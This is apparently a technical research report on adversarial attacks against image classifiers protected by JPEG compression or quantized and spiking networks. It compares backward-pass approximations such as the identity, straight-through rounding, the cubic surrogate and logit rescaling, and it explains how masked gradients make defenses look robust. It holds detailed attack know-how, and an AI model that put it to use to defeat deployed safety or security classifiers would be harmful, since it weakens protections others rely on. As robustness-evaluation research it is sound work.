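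Athalye and colleagues broke the JPEG compression defense by replacing the compression with the identity on the backward pass. But JPEG removes some patterns almost completely, and the identity is a poor approximation for those patterns.

### The codec, step by step

JPEG starts with red, green and blue values from 0 to 255 and processes them as follows:

1. **Color conversion.** Each pixel becomes one brightness value, Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, and two color (chroma) values, Cb and Cr.
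2. **Chroma averaging.** Each 2×2 group of chroma values becomes a single average, because people see less detail in color than in brightness.
3. **Cosine transform.** The codec subtracts 128 from every value and cuts each channel into blocks of 8×8. It then rewrites the 64 values p(x, y) of a block as 64 coefficients, F(u, v) = ¼ α(u) α(v) Σ p(x, y) cos((2x+1)uπ/16) cos((2y+1)vπ/16). Here α(0) is 1/√2 and every other α is 1. Each coefficient measures how much of one wave pattern the block contains, from a flat patch at (0, 0) to a fine checkerboard at (7, 7).
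4. **Division.** The codec divides each coefficient by its entry Q(u, v) in a quantization table. The standard brightness table has 16 for the flat patch and 99 for the finest pattern.
5. **Rounding.** It rounds each result to the nearest whole number. Most of the fine patterns become 0.
6. **Decoding.** The decoder multiplies by Q, reverses the cosine transform, enlarges the chroma channels, converts back to red, green and blue, and limits the values to 0–255.

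A lossless coding stage between steps 5 and 6 makes the file smaller without changing any numbers. The quality setting q scales the table's entries by 50/q if q is below 50 and by 2 − q/50 otherwise, so they double at quality 25, stay as printed at 50, and halve at 75.

Color conversion, averaging, the cosine transform, division and their reversals are linear or linear plus a constant, so they have ordinary derivatives. *Neural Imaging Pipelines*, which presented a differentiable JPEG model in 2019, identifies the rounding of the coefficients as the key problem. The decoder also rounds its output to whole gray levels, but this rounding is small enough that the identity works as its backward pass. Limiting values to 0–255 has a derivative of zero only for pixels outside the range.

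### Three backward passes

The simplest attack treats the whole codec as the identity in the backward pass. *Deep Image Codec Control for Vision Models* (Reich, 2023) points out that this is equivalent to a method from research on hiding data in images, which treats the compression error as fixed noise added to the image.

Another choice is straight-through rounding, which uses the identity only for step 5 and differentiates the other steps exactly. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (Fardin, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses it to perturb photographs of faces so that people can't easily train an image generator on them. The perturbation has to survive the compression that social networks apply.

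The last option replaces rounding with a surrogate. Shin and Song, in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images* (2017), used

h(r) = round(r) + (r − round(r))³

where r is a coefficient after division by its table entry. The slope is 3(r − round(r))², which is 0 at a whole number and rises to 0.75 near a half. The surrogate is never more than 0.125 from true rounding. It isn't continuous, since it still jumps by 0.75 at each half, but its slope is nonzero almost everywhere.

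To compare the three, take one brightness block and write D for the cosine transform as a 64×64 matrix. Let v be the gradient of the loss with respect to the decoded block. Leaving aside the limits on pixel values, the gradient that reaches the original block is

u = Dᵀ · S · D · v

where S is a diagonal matrix of rounding slopes. The division by Q and the multiplication by Q cancel. With true rounding, S is zero almost everywhere and so is u.

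Straight-through rounding sets every slope in S to 1. Because DᵀD is the identity matrix, u then equals v, the same result as treating the whole codec as the identity in the backward pass. So for brightness, differentiating the cosine transform doesn't help the attacker if the rounding slope is constant.

Straight-through rounding and the whole-codec identity differ only in how they handle color. Chroma averaging reduces each 2×2 group of pixels from 12 values to 6, so it erases half of the independent ways to change the image. For example, it erases a change that makes one pixel bluer and its neighbor less blue while keeping the brightness of both the same. The whole-codec identity passes back a gradient for these changes, but straight-through rounding does not.

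In *MetaCloak-JPEG*, Fardin and colleagues argue that straight-through rounding lets the optimizer favor the frequencies that survive compression. But their codec, as they describe it, has no chroma averaging, so its backward pass is the identity, and any information about which frequencies survive has to come from the forward pass. They also report a nonzero gradient at every pixel, but this doesn't show that the gradient points in a useful direction. They tested four images and used a proxy for the quality of the generated pictures. Their claim to be the first to send gradients through JPEG for this purpose overlooks Shin and Song.

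### Where the identity wastes the budget

If an attacker may change every pixel by up to 4 gray levels (4/255), the most they can move a cosine transform coefficient is 4 times the sum of the absolute values of the weights in its formula. This calculation is original to this report. The table compares this maximum with the quantization step at quality 50. A coefficient that starts at zero has to move by more than half a step, or it rounds back to zero.

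| Brightness coefficient | Step | Half a step | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), flat patch | 16 | 8 | 32 |
| (1, 1) | 12 | 6 | 26 |
| (3, 3) | 29 | 14.5 | 26 |
| (5, 5) | 104 | 52 | 26 |
| (7, 7), finest pattern | 99 | 49.5 | 26 |

The attacker can push the coefficient at (1, 1) across two jumps, but can't push the one at (7, 7) across any unless it starts at least 23 away from zero, and in photographs the finest patterns are usually weak. If they start at zero, 35 of the 64 brightness coefficients can't be pushed across a jump.

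An identity backward pass still sends gradient to the coefficients that JPEG erases. This is harmful because all the patterns share the same pixels. Suppose that brightening a pixel would raise the loss at a rate of 1 through a pattern that survives JPEG, and lower it at a rate of 2 through a pattern that JPEG erases. The identity pass adds these rates to get −1, so PGD darkens the pixel. This lowers the loss, because only the first pattern reaches the classifier.

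Running exact JPEG compression in the forward pass doesn't stop the attack from adding more and more of a fine pattern. JPEG removes the pattern at every step, so the classifier's gradient keeps pointing toward more of it until the pixels reach their perturbation limit. With bit-depth reduction, by contrast, a pixel that can't cross a quantization threshold wastes only its own perturbation budget.

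The cubic surrogate reduces the waste by giving larger slopes to coefficients that are closer to a jump. At quality 50, a finest-pattern coefficient of 5 has r ≈ 0.05 and a slope of about 0.008, while one of 45 is close to a jump and has a slope of 0.62. But the surrogate can also miss changes the attacker could make to the coarse patterns. A coefficient at (1, 1) that lies exactly on a level gets a slope of 0, even though the attacker could move it by two steps.

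The waste also depends on the JPEG quality setting. At quality 75, half a quantization step for the finest pattern is about 25. A budget of 4 gray levels could just produce a change that large, but only by using every pixel in the block for that one pattern. At quality 25, half a step is 99, which the same budget can't reach.

### Shin and Song's experiment

Shin and Song attacked ResNet-50 on the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. Unlike BPDA, their attack used the surrogate codec on both the forward and backward passes. It took ten gradient steps, each a tenth of the budget. They then tested the resulting images with the real JPEG encoder and decoder in TensorFlow.

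Their hardest test was a targeted attack, which had to make the classifier give one particular wrong label out of 1,000. This table gives the percentage of images on which it succeeded with a budget of 7/255.

| Gradient computed through | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier without JPEG | 99.2 | 9.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| JPEG at quality 25 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 14.2 | 64.5 |
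| All four settings together | 97.2 | 90.5 | 84.2 | 69.1 |

Against JPEG at quality 25, the attack that ignored the defense succeeded on 1 image in 1,000, and the attack on all four settings succeeded on 691. Shin and Song describe this as a 691-fold increase, but the ratio depends heavily on that single image. The absolute change, from almost never to more than two times in three, is better evidence. With a budget of 9/255, the combined attack reached 82.9% at quality 25. (The text of the paper has 89.2%, apparently because two digits changed places.)

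Untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label is a success, worked with smaller perturbations. At JPEG quality 25, the classifier labeled 60.2% of clean images correctly. With a perturbation budget of 3/255, the attack that ignored JPEG reduced accuracy to 44.2%, and the combined attack reduced it to 10.6%.

### Why one quality level isn't enough

In the middle row of the table, the attack built for JPEG quality 25 succeeded 64.5% of the time against that defense but, surprisingly, only 1.3% of the time against the undefended classifier.

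The jumps are in different places at different quality levels. Take the coefficient at (1, 1), whose table entry is 12, and suppose that it starts at 10 and the attacker raises it to 13:

| Setting | Step | Decoded before | Decoded after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No JPEG | none | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| Quality 75 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Quality 50 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Quality 25 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 24 |

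At quality 25, the small change crosses a rounding threshold and becomes eight times as large. At the other two levels it disappears, and without JPEG it stays small. An attack tuned to quality 25 relies on many such crossings, so it loses most of its effect when the defender changes the setting. In the untargeted test at 3/255, an attack built for quality 50 reduced accuracy to 0.6% at quality 50 but only to 45.9% at quality 25, which was slightly worse for the attacker than ignoring JPEG.

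Shin and Song's remedy is to compute the loss Lᵢ at several quality levels and combine the gradients:

u = Σᵢ (1 − wᵢ) · ∇Lᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(Lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ)

In the untargeted version, the level with the smallest loss, where the attack is doing worst, gets the largest weight. For example, losses of 0.2 and 2.2 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The method resembles EOT, except that the levels are fixed and their weights change as the attack progresses.

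Combining quality levels weakens the attack when the budget is small. At 1/255, the untargeted attack built only for quality 25 reduced accuracy at that level to 12.9%, while the combined attack reduced it only to 27.9%. In the targeted test at 7/255, however, the combined attack did better at quality 25 than the specialized one, 69.1% against 64.5%. Shin and Song don't explain this. The copy without JPEG may supply a gradient that moves coefficients toward a jump when they lie where the surrogate is almost flat.

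The combined attack was tested only at the quality levels used to build it, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would work at others, such as 35 or 60. It could overfit to those levels, as attacks on random resizing overfitted to a fixed set of transformations. Fardin and colleagues instead draw a new quality at random for each step, starting near 95 and gradually extending the range down to 50. An attacker who doesn't control the compression has to guess even the range. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks* (2023) uses data to choose the quality setting, because that setting largely determines how well a simulated JPEG step matches a given social network.

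### Later versions of differentiable JPEG

Several groups have since built differentiable JPEG codecs, often for purposes other than attack. These codecs keep the linear steps and differ mainly in how they treat rounding. *Invertible Image Signal Processing* (2021), for example, approximates rounding with a Fourier series, a sum of sine waves. *Learned JPEG Compression for DNN Vision* (2026) replaces rounding with soft quantizers that are differentiable everywhere.

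*Differentiable JPEG* (Reich, Debnath and colleagues, 2024) adds details that earlier differentiable versions left out. Real JPEG rounds the entries of the scaled quantization table down to whole numbers, keeps them between 1 and 255, and limits the output pixels to their valid range. These details matter most under strong compression. Reich's thesis, which contains the same work, measures how closely each version matches a real codec using peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises by 10 decibels when the squared error falls to a tenth. For qualities from 1 to 10, Shin and Song's version scored 31.07 decibels and the most accurate new version scored 41.14.

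The new codec's closer match to real JPEG helps an attacker less than one might expect from the figures. BPDA can run the real codec on the forward pass, so only the approximation's gradients matter. In Reich's attacks on ResNet-50 with a budget of 3/255, accuracy averaged over qualities 1 to 99 fell to 14.39% with the new codec and 15.11% with Shin and Song's. Both codecs use the cubic surrogate.

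Changing the rounding surrogate made a much larger difference. In this test, Reich kept the rest of the new codec the same and again used ten steps and a budget of 3/255. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent, so lower figures mean a stronger attack:

| Rounding surrogate | Qualities 1–10 | Qualities 11–99 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 33.36 | 71.01 | 66.83 |
| Fourier series | 20.16 | 41.95 | 39.53 |
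| Linear, slope 0.1 | 22.41 | 26.10 | 25.69 |
| Tanh | 15.20 | 23.43 | 22.52 |
| Sigmoid | 6.34 | 22.02 | 20.28 |
| Cubic | 7.97 | 15.19 | 14.39 |

The linear row stands in for straight-through rounding. Its slope is 0.1 everywhere, and this constant factor makes no difference because the attack uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. The cubic surrogate lowered accuracy more at both ranges of JPEG quality, especially under strong compression, where it removed about three quarters of the classifier's accuracy and the linear surrogate removed about a third.

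The coefficient calculation predicts this pattern. At quality 10, the step at (1, 1) is 60, and a budget of 3 gray levels can move that coefficient by only about 20. Even for coarse patterns, most coefficients that round to zero can't be moved off it, so the attack depends on the few that start close to a jump. The sigmoid has almost all of its slope near the jumps, which may be why it did best at these qualities and worse at higher ones, where the attacker can push many more coefficients across a jump.

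The Fourier series follows the staircase closely, but its slopes are poor. With the ten sine waves that Reich used, the slope is 1 at a whole number, −1 a twentieth of a step away and 21 halfway between whole numbers. It is negative over almost half of each step, so the attack pushes coefficients in those regions in the wrong direction. On this evidence, the cubic and Fourier methods are far from interchangeable for an attacker, although *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks* offers them as alternatives.

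Reich also compared straight-through rounding with the cubic slope, using exact rounding on the forward pass for both. His table reports 25.30% accuracy with straight-through rounding and 7.22% with the cubic slope at a budget of 3/255. But elsewhere the thesis gives 7.22% as the cubic slope's result for 9/255 and 15.02% as its result for 3/255. The 25.30% does seem to belong to the smaller budget, since it is close to the linear surrogate's 25.69%. The cubic slope's advantage is therefore probably about 10 percentage points, rather than the 18 the table implies.

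The 15.02% is also slightly worse for the attacker than the 14.39% from using the surrogate on both passes. Athalye and colleagues found that an exact forward pass was necessary against some defenses, but this surrogate approximates JPEG so closely that using it instead of exact JPEG on the forward pass makes little difference.

All these attacks were short, which may have made the identity backward pass less effective. Each attack took ten steps of a tenth of the budget, so a pixel that reversed direction even once couldn't reach its limit. Shin and Song's combined attack at 7/255 used the same rule, and its root-mean-square change was only about 2.9 gray levels out of a possible 7. A noisier gradient causes more reversals, but a longer attack with larger steps could compensate for them.

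### A longer attack on newer classifiers

Guesmi and Shafique (2025) attacked JPEG as one of the baselines in *DRIFT*, which proposes a defense made of several small trained filters. They combined BPDA with EOT and used 40 steps and a budget of 4/255. They name the identity and average pooling as possible stand-ins on the backward pass. EOT shouldn't have added anything, since JPEG at a fixed quality isn't random.

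The tests covered two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, a newer design. The table gives accuracy in percent at JPEG quality 50. In the middle column, the attacker knew the classifier but not the defense.

| Classifier | Clean images | PGD that ignores JPEG | PGD with BPDA and EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2 | 44.97 | 41.27 | 0 |
| Inception-v3 | 76.72 | 37.57 | 0 |
| DeiT-S | 80.95 | 19.05 | 0 |
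| ViT-B/16 | 74.07 | 35.45 | 0 |

AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, also reduced all four to 0% when they adapted it in the same way.

Guesmi and Shafique's result for JPEG agrees with the earlier break by Athalye and colleagues, and it holds on four quite different networks. However, they had a reason to want a weak baseline, and their clean accuracy for ResNet-v2 is oddly low. By comparison, compression at quality 50 lowered the accuracy of Shin and Song's ResNet-50 by only 6 points, from 70.7% to 64.7%. At moderate quality, a rough backward pass seems to be sufficient if the attack takes enough steps. Reich's results suggest that a better rounding slope is worth using when the attack has to be short or the compression is severe.

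## What if the quantization is inside the classifier?

In the attacks on rounding, thermometer codes and JPEG, the classifier f was an ordinary network with an exact gradient, so the attacker only had to replace the preprocessor's derivative. Other networks round their own weights or activations. Since 2017, researchers have disagreed about whether this rounding makes them harder to fool.

Designers usually train such a network with a straight-through estimator, so its code already contains a backward pass. An attacker who computes the input gradient usually gets a nonzero result, and a check for zero gradients finds nothing wrong. But the gradient contains one approximation for every layer with quantized activations. As with JPEG rounding, it would do no harm if each layer's approximation were off only by a constant factor. Errors that differ from unit to unit are worse, because every earlier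 layer mixes them and adds its own.

An attacker does not need to approximate the gradient when only the weights are quantized. A layer that computes Wx has the derivative W with respect to x, whether the entries of W are −1 and +1 or ordinary real numbers. Training updates the weights, so it needs the straight-through estimator for them, but an attacker changes only the image. Activations depend on the image, so rounding them blocks the gradient.

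### Binarized networks that looked robust

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, binarized the weights and activations in the hidden layers of a small image classifier. They attacked it on MNIST with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single gradient step as large as the budget, here 0.3. They also transferred FGSM examples from a substitute network. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of their largest networks:

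| Network | White-box FGSM | Transferred FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 17 | 73 |
| Binary | 78 | 39 |
| Binary with learned scaling | 16 | 54 |

The binary network seems much more robust than the full-precision one under white-box attack, but transferred adversarial examples reduce its accuracy to half of what it is under that attack. When a transfer attack is stronger than a white-box attack, it is usually a sign of a masked gradient.

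Galloway and colleagues themselves found a cause of the apparent robustness to FGSM. The classifier's last layer gives each class a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. In a binary network with 64 filters in its first layer, the logits were about four times as large as in the full-precision version. With logits this large, the softmax gives the top class a probability of almost exactly 1, and the gradient of the loss vanishes. The scaled version of the binary network multiplies the hidden activations by a small learned factor, which removes both this effect and the apparent robustness.

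They still believed that binarization helped against stronger attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. After 1,000 iterations, the binary network was 19% accurate and the full-precision network 0%. The 19% measures how often the search failed, because the attack doesn't limit the size of the perturbation and a perfect search would always succeed, if necessary by turning the image into a real picture of the target digit.

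A variant with random weights in one layer kept 71% accuracy after 100 attack iterations, a result that Galloway and colleagues feature in their conclusion. By 1,000 iterations, accuracy had fallen to 38%. The attack used one new draw of the weights at each step, whereas EOT would have averaged over several.

### Activations that saturate

In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) reached the opposite conclusion about ordinary activation quantization. They differentiated each rounding step with the stop-gradient form of the straight-through estimator and attacked a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. Rounding activations to 4 bits lowered clean accuracy only from 94.8% to 93.9%, but it cut accuracy under attack from 39.3% to 19.0%.

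They attribute this to the forward pass. Rounding the first layer's outputs to 3 bits shrank the difference between clean and attacked images for perturbations up to about 3/255 and enlarged it for larger ones. The difference also grows from layer to layer, so a perturbation that is small enough for rounding to remove at first can be large by a later layer.

The proposed remedy penalizes layers that amplify changes in their inputs. On its own, with 1-bit activations, it raised accuracy from 39% to 53% under FGSM but from 1% to 4% under ten-step PGD, so most of the gain depended on the attack being weak. When combined with adversarial training using PGD, it raised accuracy under PGD from 44% to 50%.

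Lin and colleagues also re-examined a 2018 defense by Rakin and colleagues, which passes activations through the tanh function before rounding them. They trained three versions of ResNet-18 on adversarial examples, two of which had 2-bit activations. ReLU6 is a ReLU capped at 6.

| Activations | Clean | White-box PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.47 | 50.51 | 65.58 |
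| Tanh, 2 bits | 81.60 | 71.03 | 61.57 |
| ReLU6, 2 bits | 78.97 | 48.90 | 59.44 |

Only the tanh network is more accurate under the white-box attack than on transferred examples. The transferred examples, which were made without any information about its weights, reduce its accuracy to 61.57%, so its true robust accuracy can't be higher than that.

Here the straight-through estimator replaced the zero derivative of the rounding, but the gradient still vanished in the tanh before it, whose true derivative is nearly zero for large inputs. At an input of 3, the slope is about 0.01, and several such layers in a row shrink the gradient to almost nothing. Adversarial training may have pushed activations into these flat regions because that weakened the attack used in training, much as it did with thermometer codes. An attacker could apply BPDA to the tanh as well.

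### One to four bits

To separate the effects of weights and activations, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, quantized either the weights alone or both. They ran five attacks on each network. FGSM, BIM (PGD without a random start) and Carlini–Wagner use gradients. SPSA and ZOO only query the network. SPSA estimates a gradient by moving all the pixels at random, while ZOO moves one pixel at a time by a tiny amount. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent:

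| Network | FGSM | BIM | Carlini–Wagner | SPSA | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 12 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1-bit weights only | 11 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1-bit weights and activations | 66 | 66 | 11 | 16 | 56 |
| 2-bit weights and activations | 19 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 83 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 18 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 73 |

Quantizing only the weights changed almost nothing. With both weights and activations at 2 or 4 bits, BIM with the straight-through estimator worked as well as it did at full precision, so a dozen or so approximations in a row aren't necessarily a problem. ZOO failed on these networks because its tiny input changes either left every rounded activation the same or caused a sudden jump.

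On the fully binarized network, repeating the gradient step, as BIM does, didn't help at all. SPSA, which uses no gradient and had the same budget of 0.03, did far better than BIM. Bernhard and colleagues credit the success of Carlini–Wagner to the straight-through estimator, but BIM also needs a gradient through the same rounded activations, so the estimator can't fully explain the difference. Carlini–Wagner and SPSA both work on the logits, whereas BIM uses the loss after the softmax, which can saturate. Carlini–Wagner also had no fixed budget, and its largest change to any pixel averaged 0.08.

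When ZOO succeeded on a 2-bit network, its perturbations were less than a quarter the length of Carlini–Wagner's. Bernhard and colleagues take this as evidence that the straight-through gradient is inaccurate there. The difference may just be a selection effect, since ZOO fooled the network on only a small share of images, probably those that were already close to being misclassified.

### Rescaling the logits by one number

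Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, showed that the softmax alone could account for most of the apparent robustness. They write the gradient as a product of two factors:

∇ₓL = Jᵀ · (p − y)

J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the image, p is the vector of predicted probabilities, and y is the vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The straight-through estimator supplies the missing derivatives inside J but does not affect p − y. If p − y is zero, the gradient is zero regardless of J.

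Suppose there are ten classes and the right one has a logit 120 above all the others. Each wrong class then has a probability of about e⁻¹²⁰, or 10⁻⁵². The smallest positive number in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores 0, and p − y is exactly zero. PGD then doesn't move at any step size.

Multiplying every logit by β = 0.05 reduces the gap to 6, which gives the right class a probability of 97.8% and makes the gradient usable again. The rescaling preserves the order of the logits, so every image keeps its predicted label. An adversarial example for the rescaled network is therefore also adversarial for the original.

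If β is too large, the softmax saturates, and if it is too small, the gradient shrinks because β also multiplies J. Gupta and Ajanthan give two ways to choose it. Network Jacobian scaling works like this:

1. Compute J for 100 test images and find its singular values, which measure how much J stretches changes in different directions.
2. Set β to 1 divided by their mean. For a ResNet-18 with binary weights the mean was 35, so β is about 0.03.
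3. Check that the right class has a probability below 1 − ρ, with ρ = 0.01. If it doesn't, lower β until β < ln((d − 1)(1 − ρ)/ρ)/γ, where d is the number of classes and γ is the gap between the highest and lowest logits. In the example, this limit is 6.79/120, or 0.057.
4. Run PGD as usual, with β times the logits in the loss.

Their other method, Hessian norm scaling, tries 100 values of β on each image and keeps the one that maximizes the curvature of the loss, since the curvature vanishes if β is too small or too large. Computing one FGSM example took 0.015 seconds without scaling, 0.016 with the Jacobian method and 0.093 with the Hessian method.

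The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Auto-PGD adjusts its step size automatically, and in these tests it used the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which divides one gap between logits by another so any common scale cancels. The last column is for the Jacobian method.

| Network | PGD | PGD, 20 restarts | Auto-PGD, DLR | Rescaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 26.98 | 17.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
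| VGG-16, binary weights | 47.32 | 38.49 | 8.23 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 8.57 | 1.94 | 6.32 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 78.01 | 59.26 | 0.38 | 0.01 |

The networks with binary weights are the clearest evidence that a better substitute for rounding in the backward pass wouldn't have been enough. Their input gradient contains no straight-through step, yet PGD failed on up to 47% of images.

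These rows seem to conflict with Bernhard and colleagues' finding that binary weights made no difference. The reason is probably that Bernhard and colleagues kept the last layer at full precision, while Gupta and Ajanthan binarized every layer. When Gupta and Ajanthan tested ImageNet networks with full-precision first and last layers and scaling factors in between, plain PGD succeeded completely.

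They attribute the improvement to zero derivatives becoming nonzero. Their measurements support this for ResNet-18 with binary weights, where scaling raised the average length of the gradient's sign vector from 43.9 to 55.5, about the maximum for a CIFAR-10 image. If each image had either a full gradient or none, about a fifth had none before scaling. But with binary activations as well, the length was already 55.5 before scaling, so something else must have helped in that case.

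I think the direction of the gradient changed. Suppose one wrong class's logit is 20 below the right one's and another's is 25 below. The closer class then has e⁵ (about 148) times as much influence on the gradient. With β = 0.1 the ratio is only about 1.6, which can change the gradient's sign at many pixels.

Rescaling did little against networks that Gupta and Ajanthan had trained on adversarial examples. The Jacobian method lowered the accuracy of one such network with binary weights only from 41.34% to 40.76%, and a fixed β of 0.1 made the attack much weaker, leaving accuracy at 54.22%. Scaling also can't recover a direction in which J is zero. Gupta and Ajanthan tested only binary networks, though they expect the method to work with more bits.

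### Eight-bit networks today

Most deployed quantized networks are less extreme. *AERIAL* (2026) covers classifiers of brain recordings with 8-bit arithmetic, and there is no sign of masking at this precision. Direct attacks left a network quantized after training with 22.57% accuracy, and attacks transferred from the full-precision original left it with 22.78%. The gradient of a version quantized during training pointed in nearly the same direction as the original's, with a cosine similarity of 0.998.

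*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a survey of language models on phones and other small devices, says that masked gradients in heavily quantized networks give a false sense of security. It adds that transfer attacks often work better on quantized models than on full-precision ones. The evidence for this is mixed, since Bernhard and colleagues found poor transfer between full-precision and low-bit networks. Quantizing a network to 1 bit changes its function far more than quantizing it to 8 bits, which leaves the function nearly the same. The survey also recommends EOT, but averaging over random draws doesn't help against deterministic rounding unless the attacker adds the randomness.

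### Spiking networks

Each unit in a spiking network adds up its inputs over several time steps. It outputs 1 when the running total, called the membrane potential, crosses a threshold, and 0 otherwise. As with binary activations, the derivative is zero almost everywhere, so designers train these networks with a surrogate gradient, the slope of a smooth curve such as the arctangent, which is steepest at the threshold and flattens out on both sides.

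The surrogate doesn't affect the forward pass, so someone who has only the finished network can't tell which one its designers used. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) addresses this with a surrogate that adapts to the membrane potential. Even knowing the training surrogate may not help much. According to *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025), attackers commonly reuse it, but the resulting attack can be weak. Its evaluation instead runs each attack with several surrogates in turn until one succeeds, and adds a black-box attack.

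This matters for claims that spiking networks are naturally robust. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) reports that SEW-ResNet, an undefended design, does about as well as several purpose-built defenses, and suggests that its sparse input gradients are the reason. The study checks gradient size to rule out masking, but a surrogate gradient can have a normal size and still point in a poor direction. An attacker would also see sparse gradients if the surrogate suited the network badly.

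*Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that another undefended spiking network, a VGG-11, has only 5.92% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under FGSM. The paper's defense moves membrane potentials away from the threshold, leaving 40% fewer units near it. A small perturbation should then flip fewer units, which is real protection. But most surrogates also pass little gradient to units far from the threshold, so the same change weakens the attack. Black-box attacks and surrogates with wider slopes would help separate the two effects.

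### QCLR

*QCLR* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem isn't settled. It defends networks that use the positions of a person's joints over time to recognize human actions. QCLR rounds every input coordinate to the nearest 0.1. Inside the network, it replaces each vector of spatial or temporal features with the nearest entry in a learned list, a step called vector quantization. It also rounds a set of input-dependent internal weights to the nearest 0.001.

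Chen and colleagues did attack QCLR through its quantizers, using BPDA with straight-through estimators. PGD took 300 steps with a budget of 0.01. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss took 100 steps with half that budget. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified sequences that each attack fooled, for a network called SkeletonCLR on a standard set of 60 actions:

| Quantization | PGD, budget 0.01 | Auto-PGD, budget 0.005 |
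|---|---|---|
| None | 99.98 | 99.42 |
| Input only | 84.46 | 59.93 |
| Features only | 5.94 | 100 |
| Input and features (QCLR) | 5.99 | 54.86 |

Any perturbation within 0.005 is also within 0.01, so with only the features quantized, an adversarial example existed for every sequence at a budget of 0.01. PGD missed 94% of them. The quantized features masked the gradient from PGD but provided no robustness at this budget. Against full QCLR, an ideal attack with the same budget must succeed at least 54.86% of the time, about nine times PGD's success rate.

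Chen and colleagues interpret the results differently, saying that QCLR absorbs small perturbations "rather than merely obfuscating gradients" and that its two kinds of quantization complement each other. The table contradicts this for the features.

Both attacks used straight-through estimators, so the estimator alone can't explain why PGD failed. The attacks differed in the loss and in how they chose step sizes. The DLR loss ignores the scale of the logits, so a saturated softmax is an obvious possible cause, as in the binary networks. Rescaling the logits in PGD would be an easy test, but Chen and colleagues don't report trying it.

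Rounding the input may provide some real protection. If coordinates are spread evenly and the levels are 0.1 apart, an attacker with a budget of 0.005 can change the rounded value of only about 10% of them. That share rises to 20% when the levels are 0.05 apart and 100% when they are 0.01 apart. Auto-PGD's success rate against the full defense also rises as the levels get closer, from 54.86% to 67.62% to 89.09%. These rates are lower bounds, because a better attack could succeed more often.

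QCLR also forced a black-box attack called BASAR to make larger changes. BASAR always ends with a successful example, so the useful measure is how far it moves the joints on average. That distance rose from 0.09 on the undefended network to 0.36 with QCLR. With only the features quantized, it was 0.06, so that network was easier to fool than the undefended one. The increase to 0.36 is weak evidence that rounding the input helps, because BASAR searches by making small changes and rounding hides many of them, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

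### Proof instead of attack

For small networks, a defender can avoid choosing a backward pass by proving that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes binarized traffic-sign classifiers among its test problems. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) derives a certificate for classifiers that turn their input into thermometer codes and look up the answer in memory. A perturbation that crosses no threshold can't change their output, but the paper notes that these safe regions are local and don't guarantee robustness overall.

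## When does a closer surrogate do better than the identity?

Without a certificate, the measured robustness of a defense depends largely on the function h that the attacker differentiates in place of the preprocessor g. There are four main choices:

| Backward pass | Where the slopes come from | Cost | Suitable defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | An assumed slope of 1 for every pixel | Nothing beyond running g | Bit-depth reduction, mild compression |
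| Smooth surrogate | A formula written by hand | Programming time | Known algorithms with a few hard steps, such as JPEG |
| Learned surrogate | A network trained on inputs and outputs of g | Training, and many runs of g | Deterministic programs that the attacker can run but not differentiate |
| Exact gradient | The code of g | Memory and time | Preprocessors made of neural networks |

A surrogate helps if its slopes predict how the loss responds to changes about as large as those the attack makes. Neither a close match in value nor an exact derivative guarantees this.

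### The same defenses under different backward passes

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Keep It Real*. They put image codecs in front of ResNet-50 and attacked the defended classifier on ImageNet. Besides JPEG, they used learned codecs. In a learned codec, an encoder network turns the image into a compact set of numbers, the codec rounds them, and a decoder network rebuilds the image.

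The learned surrogate was a U-Net, a common type of network for turning one image into another, trained to reproduce each codec's output. In each of 20 epochs, the U-Net received every batch of images once unchanged and three times with added noise. The noise matters because the training loss compares only output values. To match the codec on several nearby versions of an image, the U-Net also has to learn how the output changes between them.

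The table gives accuracy in percent at a budget of 4/255. JPEG has no useful exact gradient, so the last column uses Shin and Song's smooth surrogate for it.

| Codec | Clean images | Attack that ignores the codec | Identity | U-Net | Codec's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73 | 48.76 | 10.94 | 0.98 | 78.84 |
| JPEG | 70.30 | 65.68 | 18.70 | 5.19 | 8.72 |
| ELIC | 60.03 | 58.79 | 40.00 | 17.98 | 16.43 |
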